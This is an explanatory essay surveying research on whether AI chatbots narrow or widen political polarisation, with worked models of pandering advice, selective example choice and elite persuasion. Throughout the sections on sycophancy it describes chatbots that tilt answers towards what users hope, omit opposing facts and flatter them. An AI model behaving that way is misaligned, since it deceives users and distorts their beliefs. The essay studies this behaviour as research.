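Rosen-Birch objects mainly to the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch cited a study in *Science*, summarised in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), that tested how persuasive chatbots can be. Rosen-Birch points out that the researchers had told their chatbots to persuade people, so the results don't justify moving every user a fifth of the way towards whatever an ordinary assistant says.

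The weight matters because it produces much of the convergence by itself. Suppose two users start at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot gives both of them answers that amount to a position of 50. The formula moves them to 34 and 66, so the gap falls from 40 to 32. If the chatbot's position were 90, they would end up at 42 and 74, and the gap would again be 32. In general:

new gap = 0.8 × old gap + 0.2 × (difference between the answers the two users receive)

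The simulation assumes that people move towards what they read, so the gap between users' opinions has to shrink unless the answers differ by at least as much as the users do. It is useful because it measures how far apart the answers are when the users are far apart.

Rosen-Birch also objects that nobody has shown that language models, which tend to be agreeable, change their minds as people do. This criticism is weaker, because by his own account the formula leaves out any change in the simulated user's views. But the simulated user's messages can still affect the chatbot's answers, and real people may reveal their politics in other ways or not at all.

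His complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy seems wrong, since Burn-Murdoch's test included users with personas. However, *AI Pandering*, a political science preprint that also used simulated personas, found conflicting evidence: chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and did so most with extreme personas. Both findings could be right. If a chatbot that would normally answer at 50 shifts to 70 for a user at 95, it has pandered by 20 points, but under Burn-Murdoch's formula the user still moves down to 90.

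The blog From Arse to Elbow questioned the political scale. According to the blog, a discussion with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky showed that the source data was designed to accentuate differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement away from the extremes was ordinary Democrats moving to the right. The blog also notes that the population still looked divided into two camps after the chatbots' nudges.

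No voters took part in these conversations, so they are evidence of what chatbots say to different kinds of user, but not of whether a real user would believe the answer, remember it or come back for another. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tested real Americans and found that AI could reduce polarisation, but those trials used chatbots specifically to reduce it.

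### Political knowledge in the UK trials

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied people using AI to look things up, which is closer to everyday use, in randomised trials with 2,858 UK residents. In the first trial, 1,147 people each researched two topics from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the others used a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after their research. The two topics each person did not research served as a comparison.

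Research made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones, although the average changes were at most about a fifth of a point. Luettgau and colleagues estimated almost no difference between chatbots and search, but that estimate is fairly imprecise. On the scale of their statistical model, the overall benefit of research was 0.26, and the difference between AI and search could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of AI. Chatbots clearly didn't make people worse informed, but they could have been moderately better or worse than search. They took 6–10% less time than search.

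The other 1,711 participants used GPT-4o. For some, it was instructed either to support whatever they already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned.

These results support the claim that assistants can spread accurate information, at least when people set out to research a topic. The evidence that they bring opinions closer is much weaker. Participants' political views shifted in a progressive direction after they did research, about as much with AI as with search. If left-wing and right-wing participants shifted equally, the gap between them stayed the same, but Luettgau and colleagues do not report the two groups' shifts separately.

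They also found no sign of a change in "extremism", but defined it as crossing from one side of the scale's centre to the other. Someone who went from mild to strong agreement would not count, so the measure can't rule out entrenchment. The trials also left out the most politically slanted models and tested older models, most of which couldn't search the web.

### Shared facts and different values

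Suppose two voters judge a carbon tax partly by how much it would cut emissions. The first cares a lot about emissions, and her support for the tax is 20 points plus 3 for each percentage point of emissions cut. The second cares less, and his support is 20 points plus 1 for each percentage point. A chatbot convinces both that the tax would cut emissions by 15%.

| What they believed before | Support before | Support after | Change in gap |
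|---|---|---|---|
| She believed 15%, he believed 5% | 65 and 25 | 65 and 35 | 40 to 30 |
| Both believed 5% | 35 and 25 | 65 and 35 | 10 to 30 |

In the first case, the chatbot removes a factual disagreement and the gap narrows. The remaining 30 points come from a difference in how much the voters care about emissions, which no fact about the tax will settle. In the second case, both voters had made the same mistake. Correcting it leaves them better informed and more supportive of the tax, but it also triples the gap between them.

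Accurate answers should reduce ideological polarisation most where the parties disagree about facts, such as whether an election was rigged. They should reduce it less on abortion, where people who agree on every medical fact can still want opposite laws.

Dislike of the other party may not depend much on facts. Cesi Cruz of the University of Michigan argues that it may be more useful to help people become more open to others, even if they don't all know the correct answer. A chatbot could do this by explaining fairly why someone might vote for the other side, which is different from correcting errors. Neither the simulation nor the UK trials measured how people felt about the other party.

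### Whether the chatbots' centre is neutral

When a chatbot moves everyone towards its own position, the gap between their opinions shrinks, whatever that position is. In the earlier example, chatbots at 50 and 90 each narrowed the gap to 32, but the one at 90 also raised average support from 50 to 58.

Burn-Murdoch's own results include this kind of shift, since three of his four chatbots pushed most people slightly to the left. Some people will defend the shift because expert opinion is more often right. That defence is reasonable on vaccines but much weaker on how many immigrants to admit, where experts can estimate the effects but have no special authority on which matter most. Shelly Banjo (2026), in *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, argues that chatbots pass on a fading centre-left consensus preserved in the text they learned from. If that is right, voters could be converging on the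 conventional wisdom of twenty years ago.

Network television had the same weakness, as Matthews acknowledges. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, civil rights activists challenging segregation on buses. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on air without trouble. The early broadcasts gave Americans a shared picture of the world, but that picture treated support for desegregation as a partisan opinion.

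Chatbots with different politics can also rely on the same kind of bad sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study in which ChatGPT's biased answers leaned left and Grok's mostly leaned right. Yet these two relied most on foreign state-controlled media, which ChatGPT cited in 51% of its answers on foreign policy and Grok in 44%.

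A single person can become such a source. Ben Werdmuller's *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude and an army* (2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, an AI-written website that one man set up to influence what chatbots say about the election. In tests by the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude first used established non-profit voter guides, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. Any slant on the site would reach supporters of both parties, and could bring their opinions closer together while moving both in the direction its owner prefers.

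## The case that personal assistants entrench existing opinions

Convergence requires assistants to give supporters of different parties much the same answers, and an assistant that knows who is asking may not. In the Miami Herald opinion article mentioned earlier, Northwestern University researchers Brady and Finkel (2026) argue that a chatbot trained to please people will validate their political grievances instead of challenging them. They expect advertising to make this worse, because flattered users stay longer. They also expect users to become more certain that people who disagree with them are stupid or wicked, which would increase affective polarisation.

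### How training on approval produces agreement

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreeing raises the score. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) reports that earlier research found this preference among raters.

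Even a slight preference among raters for agreeable answers can make a chatbot much more agreeable. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would then agree every time, because agreeing always scores a little better. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a chatbot from its earlier behaviour, so the real effect is smaller.

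Feedback from ordinary users can also make a model sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model update in 2025 and attributed the problem partly to giving too much weight to short-term reactions such as thumbs-up ratings. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests some causes other than user approval. A model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it, or favour text that fits what the user has already written.

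A user's political identity gives the model a lot to agree with. Someone who asks whether a tariff raised prices reveals little, but if she adds that she is a Republican, she implies views on the tariff, immigration, taxes and the president. Many political questions also have no correct answer to constrain the model, and Cheng and Reshidi cite research that found more sycophancy on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. Sycophancy still affects factual answers. In a study that Batista and Griffiths summarise, users' simple statements of belief led models to agree with wrong answers 64% of the time on average.

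Chatbots' tendency to agree with users was evident early on in politics. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak et al., 2024) found it in all five chatbots tested when users were opinionated. Chatbots with memory can now draw on a user's opinions without the user restating them. The Columbia Journalism Review describes research in which chatbots mirrored users' political beliefs.

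### Biased readers

Even a balanced answer might entrench opinions if people read it in a biased way. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. Students considered the study that supported their view more convincing and better conducted, a pattern known as biased assimilation. They also reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views.

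The finding about how people judge evidence has held up better than the finding that mixed evidence drives them apart. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their attitudes had changed, rather than measuring them before and after. When Arthur Miller and colleagues did both in 1993, people again reported becoming more extreme, but the before-and-after ratings did not show it. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found some polarisation in before-and-after ratings in 2006, mainly among people who had strong views or knew a lot about politics. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found no sign that opposing evidence made people hold their original views more strongly.

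Biased reading therefore probably slows people's shift towards the view that unwelcome evidence supports more often than it pushes them away from that view. If so, the argument that assistants entrench opinions must rest mainly on which evidence they give each person.

### A model of political advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses an AI that knows more than its user about a fact relevant to the user's decision, such as how well a policy works. The AI's objective combines accuracy with how well off the user believes they are. People feel better off when they believe a policy they like is working, so the AI has an incentive to tilt its answer towards what the user would like to believe.

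The following algebra is a simplified illustration rather than Egorov and Sonin's own model, but it reproduces their main results. Put beliefs about the policy on a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 100 (complete success). Let θ be the truth, μ the user's belief before asking, and b what the user would like to believe. A user who takes the AI's answer m at face value gives it weight w and ends up believing

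x = (1 − w)μ + wm

The AI chooses m to minimise

(m − θ)² + k(x − b)²

The first part is the cost of being inaccurate. The second is the cost of leaving the user with an unwelcome belief, and k sets how heavily that counts. The solution is

m = θ + [kw / (1 + kw²)] × (b − x₀)

where x₀ is what the user would believe after a truthful answer. The AI tilts its answer in proportion to the distance between what the user would like to believe and what the truth would leave them believing.

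Suppose the truth is 50, the user weights the answer and their earlier belief equally (w = 0.5), and comfort counts as much as accuracy (k = 1). The fraction in square brackets is then 0.4.

| User | Earlier belief | Preferred belief | AI's answer | Belief afterwards | Belief after a truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, hopes the policy works | 50 | 70 | 58 | 54 | 50 |
| Undecided, hopes it fails | 50 | 30 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
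| Thinks it works and hopes so | 70 | 70 | 54 | 62 | 60 |
| Thinks it fails and hopes so | 30 | 30 | 46 | 38 | 40 |
| Thinks it fails but hopes it works | 30 | 70 | 62 | 46 | 40 |

The two undecided users start with the same belief and ask about the same fact, but end up 8 points apart because they hope for different things. Egorov and Sonin find that users who underestimate the AI's incentive to accommodate their politics mistake that accommodation for information. Their preferences then distort their factual beliefs, and they become polarised.

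The tilt does less harm to people whose beliefs already match their hopes. The third and fourth users still converge, but more slowly. They began 40 points apart and end 24 apart, compared with 20 if the AI had told both the truth. The last user, who doubts the policy but wants it to work, receives a tilt of 12 points, three times that of the user who both believes and hopes that it works.

This agrees with a surprising result from Egorov and Sonin. In their model, political distortion matters most when people's beliefs conflict with what they want to believe, whereas the usual worry about echo chambers concerns people who hear what they both believe and want to believe. The AI can leave doubters with the belief they want only by sending a message that goes further than that belief, and such messages can be extreme. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), an account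 of the research, Egorov suggests that these people are probably also the most likely to consult AI.

A sophisticated user knows about the tilt and can correct for it. For the last user in the table, the AI's answer always equals 0.8θ + 22, where θ is the true figure. When she hears 62, she can subtract 22 and divide by 0.8 to get the true figure of 50.

She still learns less than she would from a truthful AI, because a 10-point change in the truth moves the answer by only 8 points. Answers in words are also imprecise. If she misreads one by 4 points, dividing by 0.8 to correct for the tilt turns the mistake into a 5-point error about the policy. Egorov and Sonin point out that a user's greater sophistication can even make the AI's answers worse. In the illustration, a user who corrects every answer this way lets each one move her belief further. An AI that anticipates this gains more from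 each point of tilt, so it tilts its answers more. Its first adjustment reduces the effect of a 10-point change in the truth from 8 points to about 7.

Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people receive more informative and less politically tilted advice. Suppose a user who already knows a lot about the policy gives the AI's answer a weight of only 0.2. If that user is undecided and hopes the policy works, the tilt falls from 8 points to about 4. Flattery has little effect on someone who gives the answer so little weight, so the people who depend most on the AI receive the most tilted answers.

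The theory also suggests a way to audit assistants on questions where nobody knows the truth. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can work out how responsive an AI is to the facts by varying a user's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately. In the illustration, raising the preferred belief by 1 point raises the answer by 0.4, while raising the earlier belief by 1 point lowers it by 0.2. If the truth, the preferred belief and the earlier belief all rose by 1 point, the answer would also rise by 1 point, so a 1-point rise in the truth alone must raise the answer by 0.8. Researchers can't make this calculation if they tell the assistant only which party a user supports, because a party label reflects both what people think and what they hope.

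### Examples drawn from the user's own view

People can become entrenched even if they don't care which answer is true. Batista and Griffiths analyse a user who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and shares a hypothesis with a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one draws examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and counts each example as independent evidence for the hypothesis.

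Suppose someone is 60% confident that a carbon tax costs jobs. The chatbot supplies three examples, each twice as likely if the tax costs jobs as if it doesn't. The user's odds become

(0.6 / 0.4) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 92%. The user would have reached 92% whether or not the tax costs jobs, because the chatbot chose its examples to fit the hypothesis. Another user, who starts out 60% confident that the tax does not cost jobs, sees three examples supporting that view and becomes 92% confident in it. The two users' estimates of the chance that the tax costs jobs started at 60% and 40% and are now 92% and 8%. The gap has grown from 20 percentage points to about 85.

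A chatbot that drew examples at random as if the user's hypothesis were true would include some opposing ones, so the user's confidence would usually rise more slowly. If two thirds of the examples supported the user, a set of 30 would include about 20 for and 10 against, which is still enough to make the user almost certain. Thirty examples drawn from the real world would lead both users towards the same, correct answer.

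Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users does not change. Suppose 100 people have all seen evidence that makes job losses 60% likely. Sixty ask the chatbot about the hypothesis that the tax costs jobs, and 40 ask about the hypothesis that it doesn't. After long conversations, each group is nearly certain of the hypothesis it asked about. The average is still 60%, so a poll that reported only the average would not show that an unsure public had split into two confident camps.

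Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them new sequences, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as that the numbers increase by two. The sequence 8-10-12 seems to confirm the narrower rule, while 2-8-14 shows that it is wrong.

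| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions performed much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the uninstructed chatbot, and they became far less sure of themselves. In a fifth version, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The choice of sequences therefore seems to have done more damage than the flattering tone.

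The difference in discovery between the chatbots that confirmed guesses and those that contradicted them could be due to chance, although the difference in confidence was clear. Participants also had no stake in their guesses about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths note that strong political beliefs may be harder to shift, but that the effect could also be larger in politics, where developers train models to avoid giving offence.

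### Whether users notice agreement, and whether they want it

People struggle to correct for a slant they don't notice, and an answer that matches their own view can easily seem neutral. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased than others.

People can discount a slant when someone points it out, at least if it is against their own side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message first warned participants that it was biased against their side. Users have much less reason to suspect a slant in their favour.

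*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the best evidence that users nevertheless make some allowance for sycophancy. About 1,500 Americans faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their final choice. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

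Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a simple model in which users subtract the slant they expect and then average the answer with their own opinion:

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

Suppose two groups start 40 points apart and give the AI's answer a weight (w) of 0.2. If they expect the full slant, meaning how far the answer leans towards each user, the gap falls by 8 points however large the slant is. If the AI leans 15 points towards each group and neither expects it, the gap still falls by 2 points. The gap widens only when the unexpected slant exceeds 20 points, half the initial distance between the groups. With ChatGPT's memory on, the Algorithms+Elections Project measured a shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, which looks much too small to widen the gap.

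In the experiment, a more sycophantic version of the AI reduced convergence, as the model predicts when an AI is more slanted than people are used to. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned to discount its agreeableness.

This model and the one by Batista and Griffiths make opposite assumptions about how people respond to a mildly supportive answer. Suppose a voter whose support for a tax is 70 reads an answer expressing support of 60. Her support falls if she averages the two, but rises if she treats the answer as further evidence for the tax. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants behaved more as if they were averaging, but they also became more confident that their decisions were right. People's opinions could therefore converge while becoming harder to change. Few of the tasks concerned politics. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study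 of four polarised political issues in which standard models did not affect attitudes but explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes did.

Evidence on whether people want agreement is also mixed. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the same AI again. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay on the Free Systems blog, cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these leave them less informed. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable, which may mean that people like agreement only up to a point. There was weaker evidence that participants were also less keen to use it again.

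Money may also have mattered, since many of those decisions affected what participants earned. A voter loses nothing by being wrong about a tariff, so they have less reason to give up an answer they like. The Free Systems essay adds that people asking about politics may be ambivalent, angry or testing the chatbot's limits. An answer based on a guess about what they want to hear could turn a passing mood into a settled opinion.

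### Whether an accuracy motive limits the effect

The more an AI's objective rewards accuracy, the less the AI should pander. In the political advice illustration, cutting k from 1 to 0.25 shrinks the gap that opens between the two undecided users from 8 points to about 2.4. If companies compete to sell accurate models to businesses, as Levitz expects, some of that accuracy may carry over to political answers.

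Accurate statements can still mislead, however, if the AI picks them selectively. Every sequence in Batista and Griffiths's experiment was supposed to obey the true rule, including those that left people confident in a wrong one. Likewise, a chatbot could list three real cases of job losses after a carbon tax and omit three equally real cases of job gains, and a fact-checker who checked each claim would find no errors. Agência FAPESP reports a test in which every model shifted towards the user's stated position by leaving out opposing facts and opinions, without saying anything false.

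A company that wants its AI to look accurate can have a reason to make it more sycophantic. Cheng and Reshidi analyse a company whose AI is less reliable on some topic than its advertising implies. Users don't know this and judge the AI by its answers, which they sometimes check against other sources. These checks hurt the company because a less reliable AI's answers tend to be further from the truth. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers closer to what the user already believes, even though it isn't directly rewarded for agreement.

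Partisans plausibly do check answers more often when the answers contradict their views, since the students in the 1979 experiment were much harder on the study that contradicted them. Suppose the AI's best estimate of a policy's success is 50 and the user expects 70. An answer of 60 is less likely to prompt a check than an answer of 50. If users checked every answer equally often, the incentive to move answers toward their expectations would disappear, but the company still wouldn't do best by reporting 50. A reliable AI relies more on its own evidence and less on what people already assume, so its answers tend to be further from those assumptions. A less reliable AI would imitate it by exaggerating its disagreement with the user, perhaps answering 40.

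## The case that whoever controls persuasion decides how divided the public is

In Egorov and Sonin's model of political advice, polarisation is an unintended side effect of an AI that tries to please its users. But someone who controls a powerful persuasive AI could decide how divided they want the public to be. In December 2025 the economist Nadav Kunievsky published a model of how elites would make that decision, where elites are people who choose policies but need majority support to carry them out. Elites have long shaped opinion through schools and the mass media, which are costly and fairly imprecise. Kunievsky argues that if AI makes persuasion cheap and precise, elites can treat the distribution of opinion as something to design.

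The model's main result is that a single elite gains most from an evenly split public, because a little persuasion can then shift the majority either way. A rival elite can weaken or reverse this preference.

### One elite facing an uncertain future

Suppose a government chooses each year between high tariffs (policy 1) and low tariffs (policy 0). The share of the public that supports high tariffs is p. The government has to adopt high tariffs if p is above one half and low tariffs if p is below one half. If p is exactly one half, it can choose either policy.

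The government's preferred policy depends on a state of the world, s, which is 1 in some years (say, during a trade dispute) and 0 in others. The government earns a payoff H in any year when the policy matches the state, and nothing otherwise. It sees this year's state before acting, but knows only the probability, π, that next year's state will be 1.

The government can move support from p to a new level p′ at a cost. The cost is convex, so each further point of change costs more than the one before. The examples below use a cost of k(p′ − p)², where k measures how costly persuasion is, so moving support by 10 points costs four times as much as moving it by 5. Support stays at the new level until someone moves it again. A payoff next year is worth β times as much as the same payoff now.

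The value V of starting a year in state s with support p is therefore

V(s, p) = max over p′ of [payoff this year − k(p′ − p)² + β(πV(1, p′) + (1 − π)V(0, p′))]

Suppose 55% of people support high tariffs and the state is 1, meaning the government wants high tariffs. It already has a majority, so raising support to 65% would cost money, gain nothing this year, and make it harder to win a majority for low tariffs if the state changed. Lowering support below 50% would lose high tariffs. So the government would either keep support at 55% or move it towards 50%. If the state is 0 instead, the government wants low tariffs and can get them by lowering support to 50%. Lowering it further would cost more and gain nothing.

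Kunievsky proves that the same reasoning holds from any starting point, even when the elite plans over infinitely many years. The elite may leave public opinion as it is, but any change it makes brings opinion closer to an even split. Once opinion is evenly split, the elite keeps it there, because it can then get either policy without having to persuade anyone.

A numerical case shows how an even split works as insurance. Let H = 1, π = 0.8 and β = 0.9, with support at 0.55, the state at 1 and one more year to plan for. The government minimises

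k(p′ − 0.55)² + 0.9 × 0.2 × k(p′ − 0.5)²

The first term is the cost of moving opinion now, and the second is the discounted expected cost of moving it to 50% next year if the state turns to 0. The solution is p′ = (0.55 + 0.18 × 0.5) / 1.18, or about 0.542. The government slightly lowers support for the policy it currently wants, in case it later wants the opposite.

### Whether cheaper persuasion speeds up the split

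In Kunievsky's simulations, an elite facing high costs intervenes only when the public is already close to evenly divided. As costs fall, it intervenes from a much wider range of starting points. Suppose only 10% of people support high tariffs and the state is 1. Raising support to 50% costs 16 at k = 100, 4 at k = 25 and 0.64 at k = 4. In the two-year case, the government intervenes only at k = 4, and the public goes from 90% agreement to an even split in a single year.

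There is weaker support for the claim that lower persuasion costs also speed up an elite that is already acting. Kunievsky's proof compares a high cost with a low one while holding the value of future opinion fixed. But a lower cost also makes it easier to correct opinion later, so the elite gains less from preparing now. In the 55% example these effects offset each other exactly, and the government moves to 0.542 whether k is 100, 25 or 4. With squared costs and H = 1, lowering k below 4 doesn't change a single elite's choices, because it can already get its way every year.

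AI might also improve forecasts of which policy an elite will want. Kunievsky finds that an elite that wants its usual policy has less reason to divide the public when it is confident that it will keep wanting that policy. When it wants an unusual policy, it moves opinion closer to an even split, because it expects to switch back soon. Better forecasting could therefore produce bursts of division around unusual events. An elite moves opinion towards an even split more aggressively if it is more patient or has more at stake.

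This argument depends on the elite sometimes changing its mind about policy. A party that always wanted high tariffs and already had 55% support for them would have no reason to give up any of that support.

### Two elites that take turns

Kunievsky then adds a rival. Elite A governs first and wants the policy to match the state, as before. Elite B governs next and always wants the opposite. Only the elite in power can move opinion, and both face the same costs.

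With two periods, B simply takes the cheapest route to the policy it wants. If the majority is on the wrong side, B can bring support to exactly 50% and choose for itself, but it will not pay more than H to do so. Let D be the distance at which the cost equals H. With squared costs,

kD² = H, so D = √(H/k)

If A leaves support at ½ + D, B gains nothing by pulling it back, and Kunievsky assumes that B then leaves it there. Kunievsky calls support at ½ + D or ½ − D a "semi-lock". The lock is partial because it blocks B in only one of the two states. For example, if A has built a large majority for high tariffs and the state turns to 0, B also wants high tariffs and gets them without having to persuade anyone.

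With the same numbers as before, A has four options worth considering. Its payoffs over the two periods are below, with the resulting level of support in brackets.

| A's choice | k = 100 | k = 25 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 1.00 (0.55) | 1.00 (0.55) | 1.00 (0.55) |
| Move to an even split | 0.75 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.50) | 0.99 (0.50) |
| Lock in high tariffs | 1.47 (0.60) | 1.16 (0.70) | 0.91 (1.00) |
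| Lock in low tariffs | −2.07 (0.40) | −1.38 (0.30) | −1.03 (0.00) |

At k = 100, B will not pay to move opinion by 10 points or more, so A needs 60% support. Raising support from 55% to 60% costs A 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. This gives A a 0.8 chance of keeping its policy next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 today. A's total payoff is 1 − 0.25 + 0.72 = 1.47. If A stayed at 55%, B would get its preferred policy in either state, and A would earn just the first period's 1.

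At k = 25, B can afford to move opinion by up to 20 points, so A has to raise support to 70%. This costs 0.56, still less than 0.72. At k = 4, the lock would require everyone to support high tariffs and would cost 0.81, so A leaves support at 55%. There is then an 80% chance that the state is 1 again and B pulls support down to exactly 50%.

Cheaper persuasion therefore moves opinion first one way and then the other. When k is 400 or more, the original 55% majority is safe from B. As k falls below 400, A needs an increasingly large majority to be safe, and it keeps paying for one until k reaches about 9.2, when a safe majority requires 83% support. At lower values of k, A stops trying to secure one.

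The point at which A gives up on unanimity depends on the assumptions. If A always wanted high tariffs and B always wanted low ones, a lock would be worth 0.9 instead of 0.72, and A would push opinion to unanimity even at k = 4. The model also makes unanimity look easier than it is. The cost depends only on how far opinion moves, so going from 90% to 100% costs the same as going from 50% to 60%, although the last tenth of the public is presumably the hardest to persuade.

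In Kunievsky's 600-period simulation of the same rivalry, high persuasion costs leave opinion unchanged over wide ranges, including ranges where most people agree. When costs are low, opinion ends up evenly split. In the two-period example, opinion stops short of an even split at k = 4 because A never governs again and so gains nothing from a public that is easy to tip. Over a long horizon, A expects to return to power. Neither elite can put a majority beyond the other's reach, so each prefers a public it can easily win over on its next turn.

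At intermediate costs, the direction depends on where opinion starts. With k = 10 and an equal chance of either state, an elite tends to strengthen a majority that already favours its policy and weaken one that doesn't. Rivalry therefore protects broad agreement only while persuasion is expensive enough to make a majority hard to overturn.

### An even split and a divided public

Kunievsky measures polarisation by how close p, the share of the public that supports a policy, is to one half. This differs from the distance between groups. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 30% of one and 70% of the other support high tariffs. Overall support is 50%, so by Kunievsky's measure the public is as polarised as it can be. If an elite then raises overall support to 60%, polarisation falls by this measure, even if the gap between the parties remains 40 percentage points.

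| | First party | Second party | Overall support | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40 points |
| Elite wins over its own side | 30% | 90% | 60% | 60 points |
| Elite wins over the other side | 50% | 70% | 60% | 20 points |

Kunievsky would count both outcomes as the same fall in polarisation, but ideological polarisation has risen in one and fallen in the other. An elite looking for the people who are easiest to persuade would probably start with its own party, which would make the model's "cohesive" public more divided along party lines.

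The measure also leaves out how strongly people hold their views. If half the public favours a tariff and half opposes it, p is 0.5 whether their preferences are mild or each side regards the other's view as a disaster. The model omits affective polarisation too. An elite that wants opinion to be easy to tip might even prefer a calm public, since people who hate the other side are presumably harder to win over. If so, the motive Kunievsky describes would give elites reason to keep the public evenly split but discourage hostility.

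Extremity does matter in *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025), which models a challenger who tells different voters different things. Campaigns did this long before AI. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign distributed two million pamphlets about his support for civil rights to African American churches. In the model, policies fall on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with the current policy at 0. The challenger knows where their own policy would fall, but voters don't. The challenger can be vague but cannot lie.

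In Titova's example, a challenger needs the support of both left-wing voters, whose ideal policy is −0.2, and right-wing voters, whose ideal is 0.4. If everyone knew the policy, any move left would lose the right-wing voters and any move right would lose the left-wing ones. But if the policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, the challenger can tell left-wing voters exactly that and tell right-wing voters only that it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Each group then finds the gamble just good enough to accept. If every position on the scale is equally likely beforehand, the challenger wins 30% of the time, compared with 0% under full information.

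When the right-wing voters' ideal moves out to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises to 34%, because those voters are less happy with the current policy and will accept a wider range of alternatives. The challenger in Titova's model can't change what voters want, but one who could would have a motive to make them more extreme. Kunievsky's elite has no such motive, because it only needs to change how many people are on each side.

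The two models also differ in what would stop the manipulation. In Titova's model, publishing every advertisement would be enough. Right-wing voters who saw the message sent to left-wing voters would learn that the policy is no further right than 0.2, and would reject it. Publication would do less against Kunievsky's elite, which doesn't need to keep its messages secret. Private conversations with an AI would also be harder to publish than advertisements.

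### Controllers who want agreement

Other models give the controller a different goal and reach a different result. In *Speaking of Opinions* (2026), the controller wants everyone to hold one particular view and can push directly on each person's opinion. The paper proves that the controller can get the whole population to agree on any opinion it chooses. In one simulation, 100 people with different views all move to the middle of the scale. Unlike in Kunievsky's model, the middle here means that everyone holds a neutral view and nobody disagrees.

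The proof shows only that a suitable set of pushes exists, and a real controller might not be able to afford them. Still, it shows that having power over opinion does not imply wanting to divide people. A government that wants a lasting consensus on defence spending, for instance, would use cheap persuasion differently from one that expects to reverse its policy next year. Walter's trials offer a small practical example, in which chatbots built to reduce polarisation did so.

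Companies with no political goal can also divide the public. According to *AI and Social Media*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, platforms that use AI to maximise engagement show people less content that conflicts with their views. This makes voters more polarised, and parties then follow them. Digital advertising separately has the same effect. Because politicians here are responding to division rather than creating it, taking persuasive AI away from them would not remove the platforms' contribution.

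### Voters who resist

In Kunievsky's model, an elite can pay to shift public support, the cost is the same for every voter, and voters don't consider who is trying to persuade them or why. Real voters do react to the source. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT became less persuasive when people were warned only that its training data leaned towards the other side and might affect its answers. An elite with a known party label could face the same resistance from half the electorate, which would make it cheaper to win over its own supporters than its opponents' supporters.

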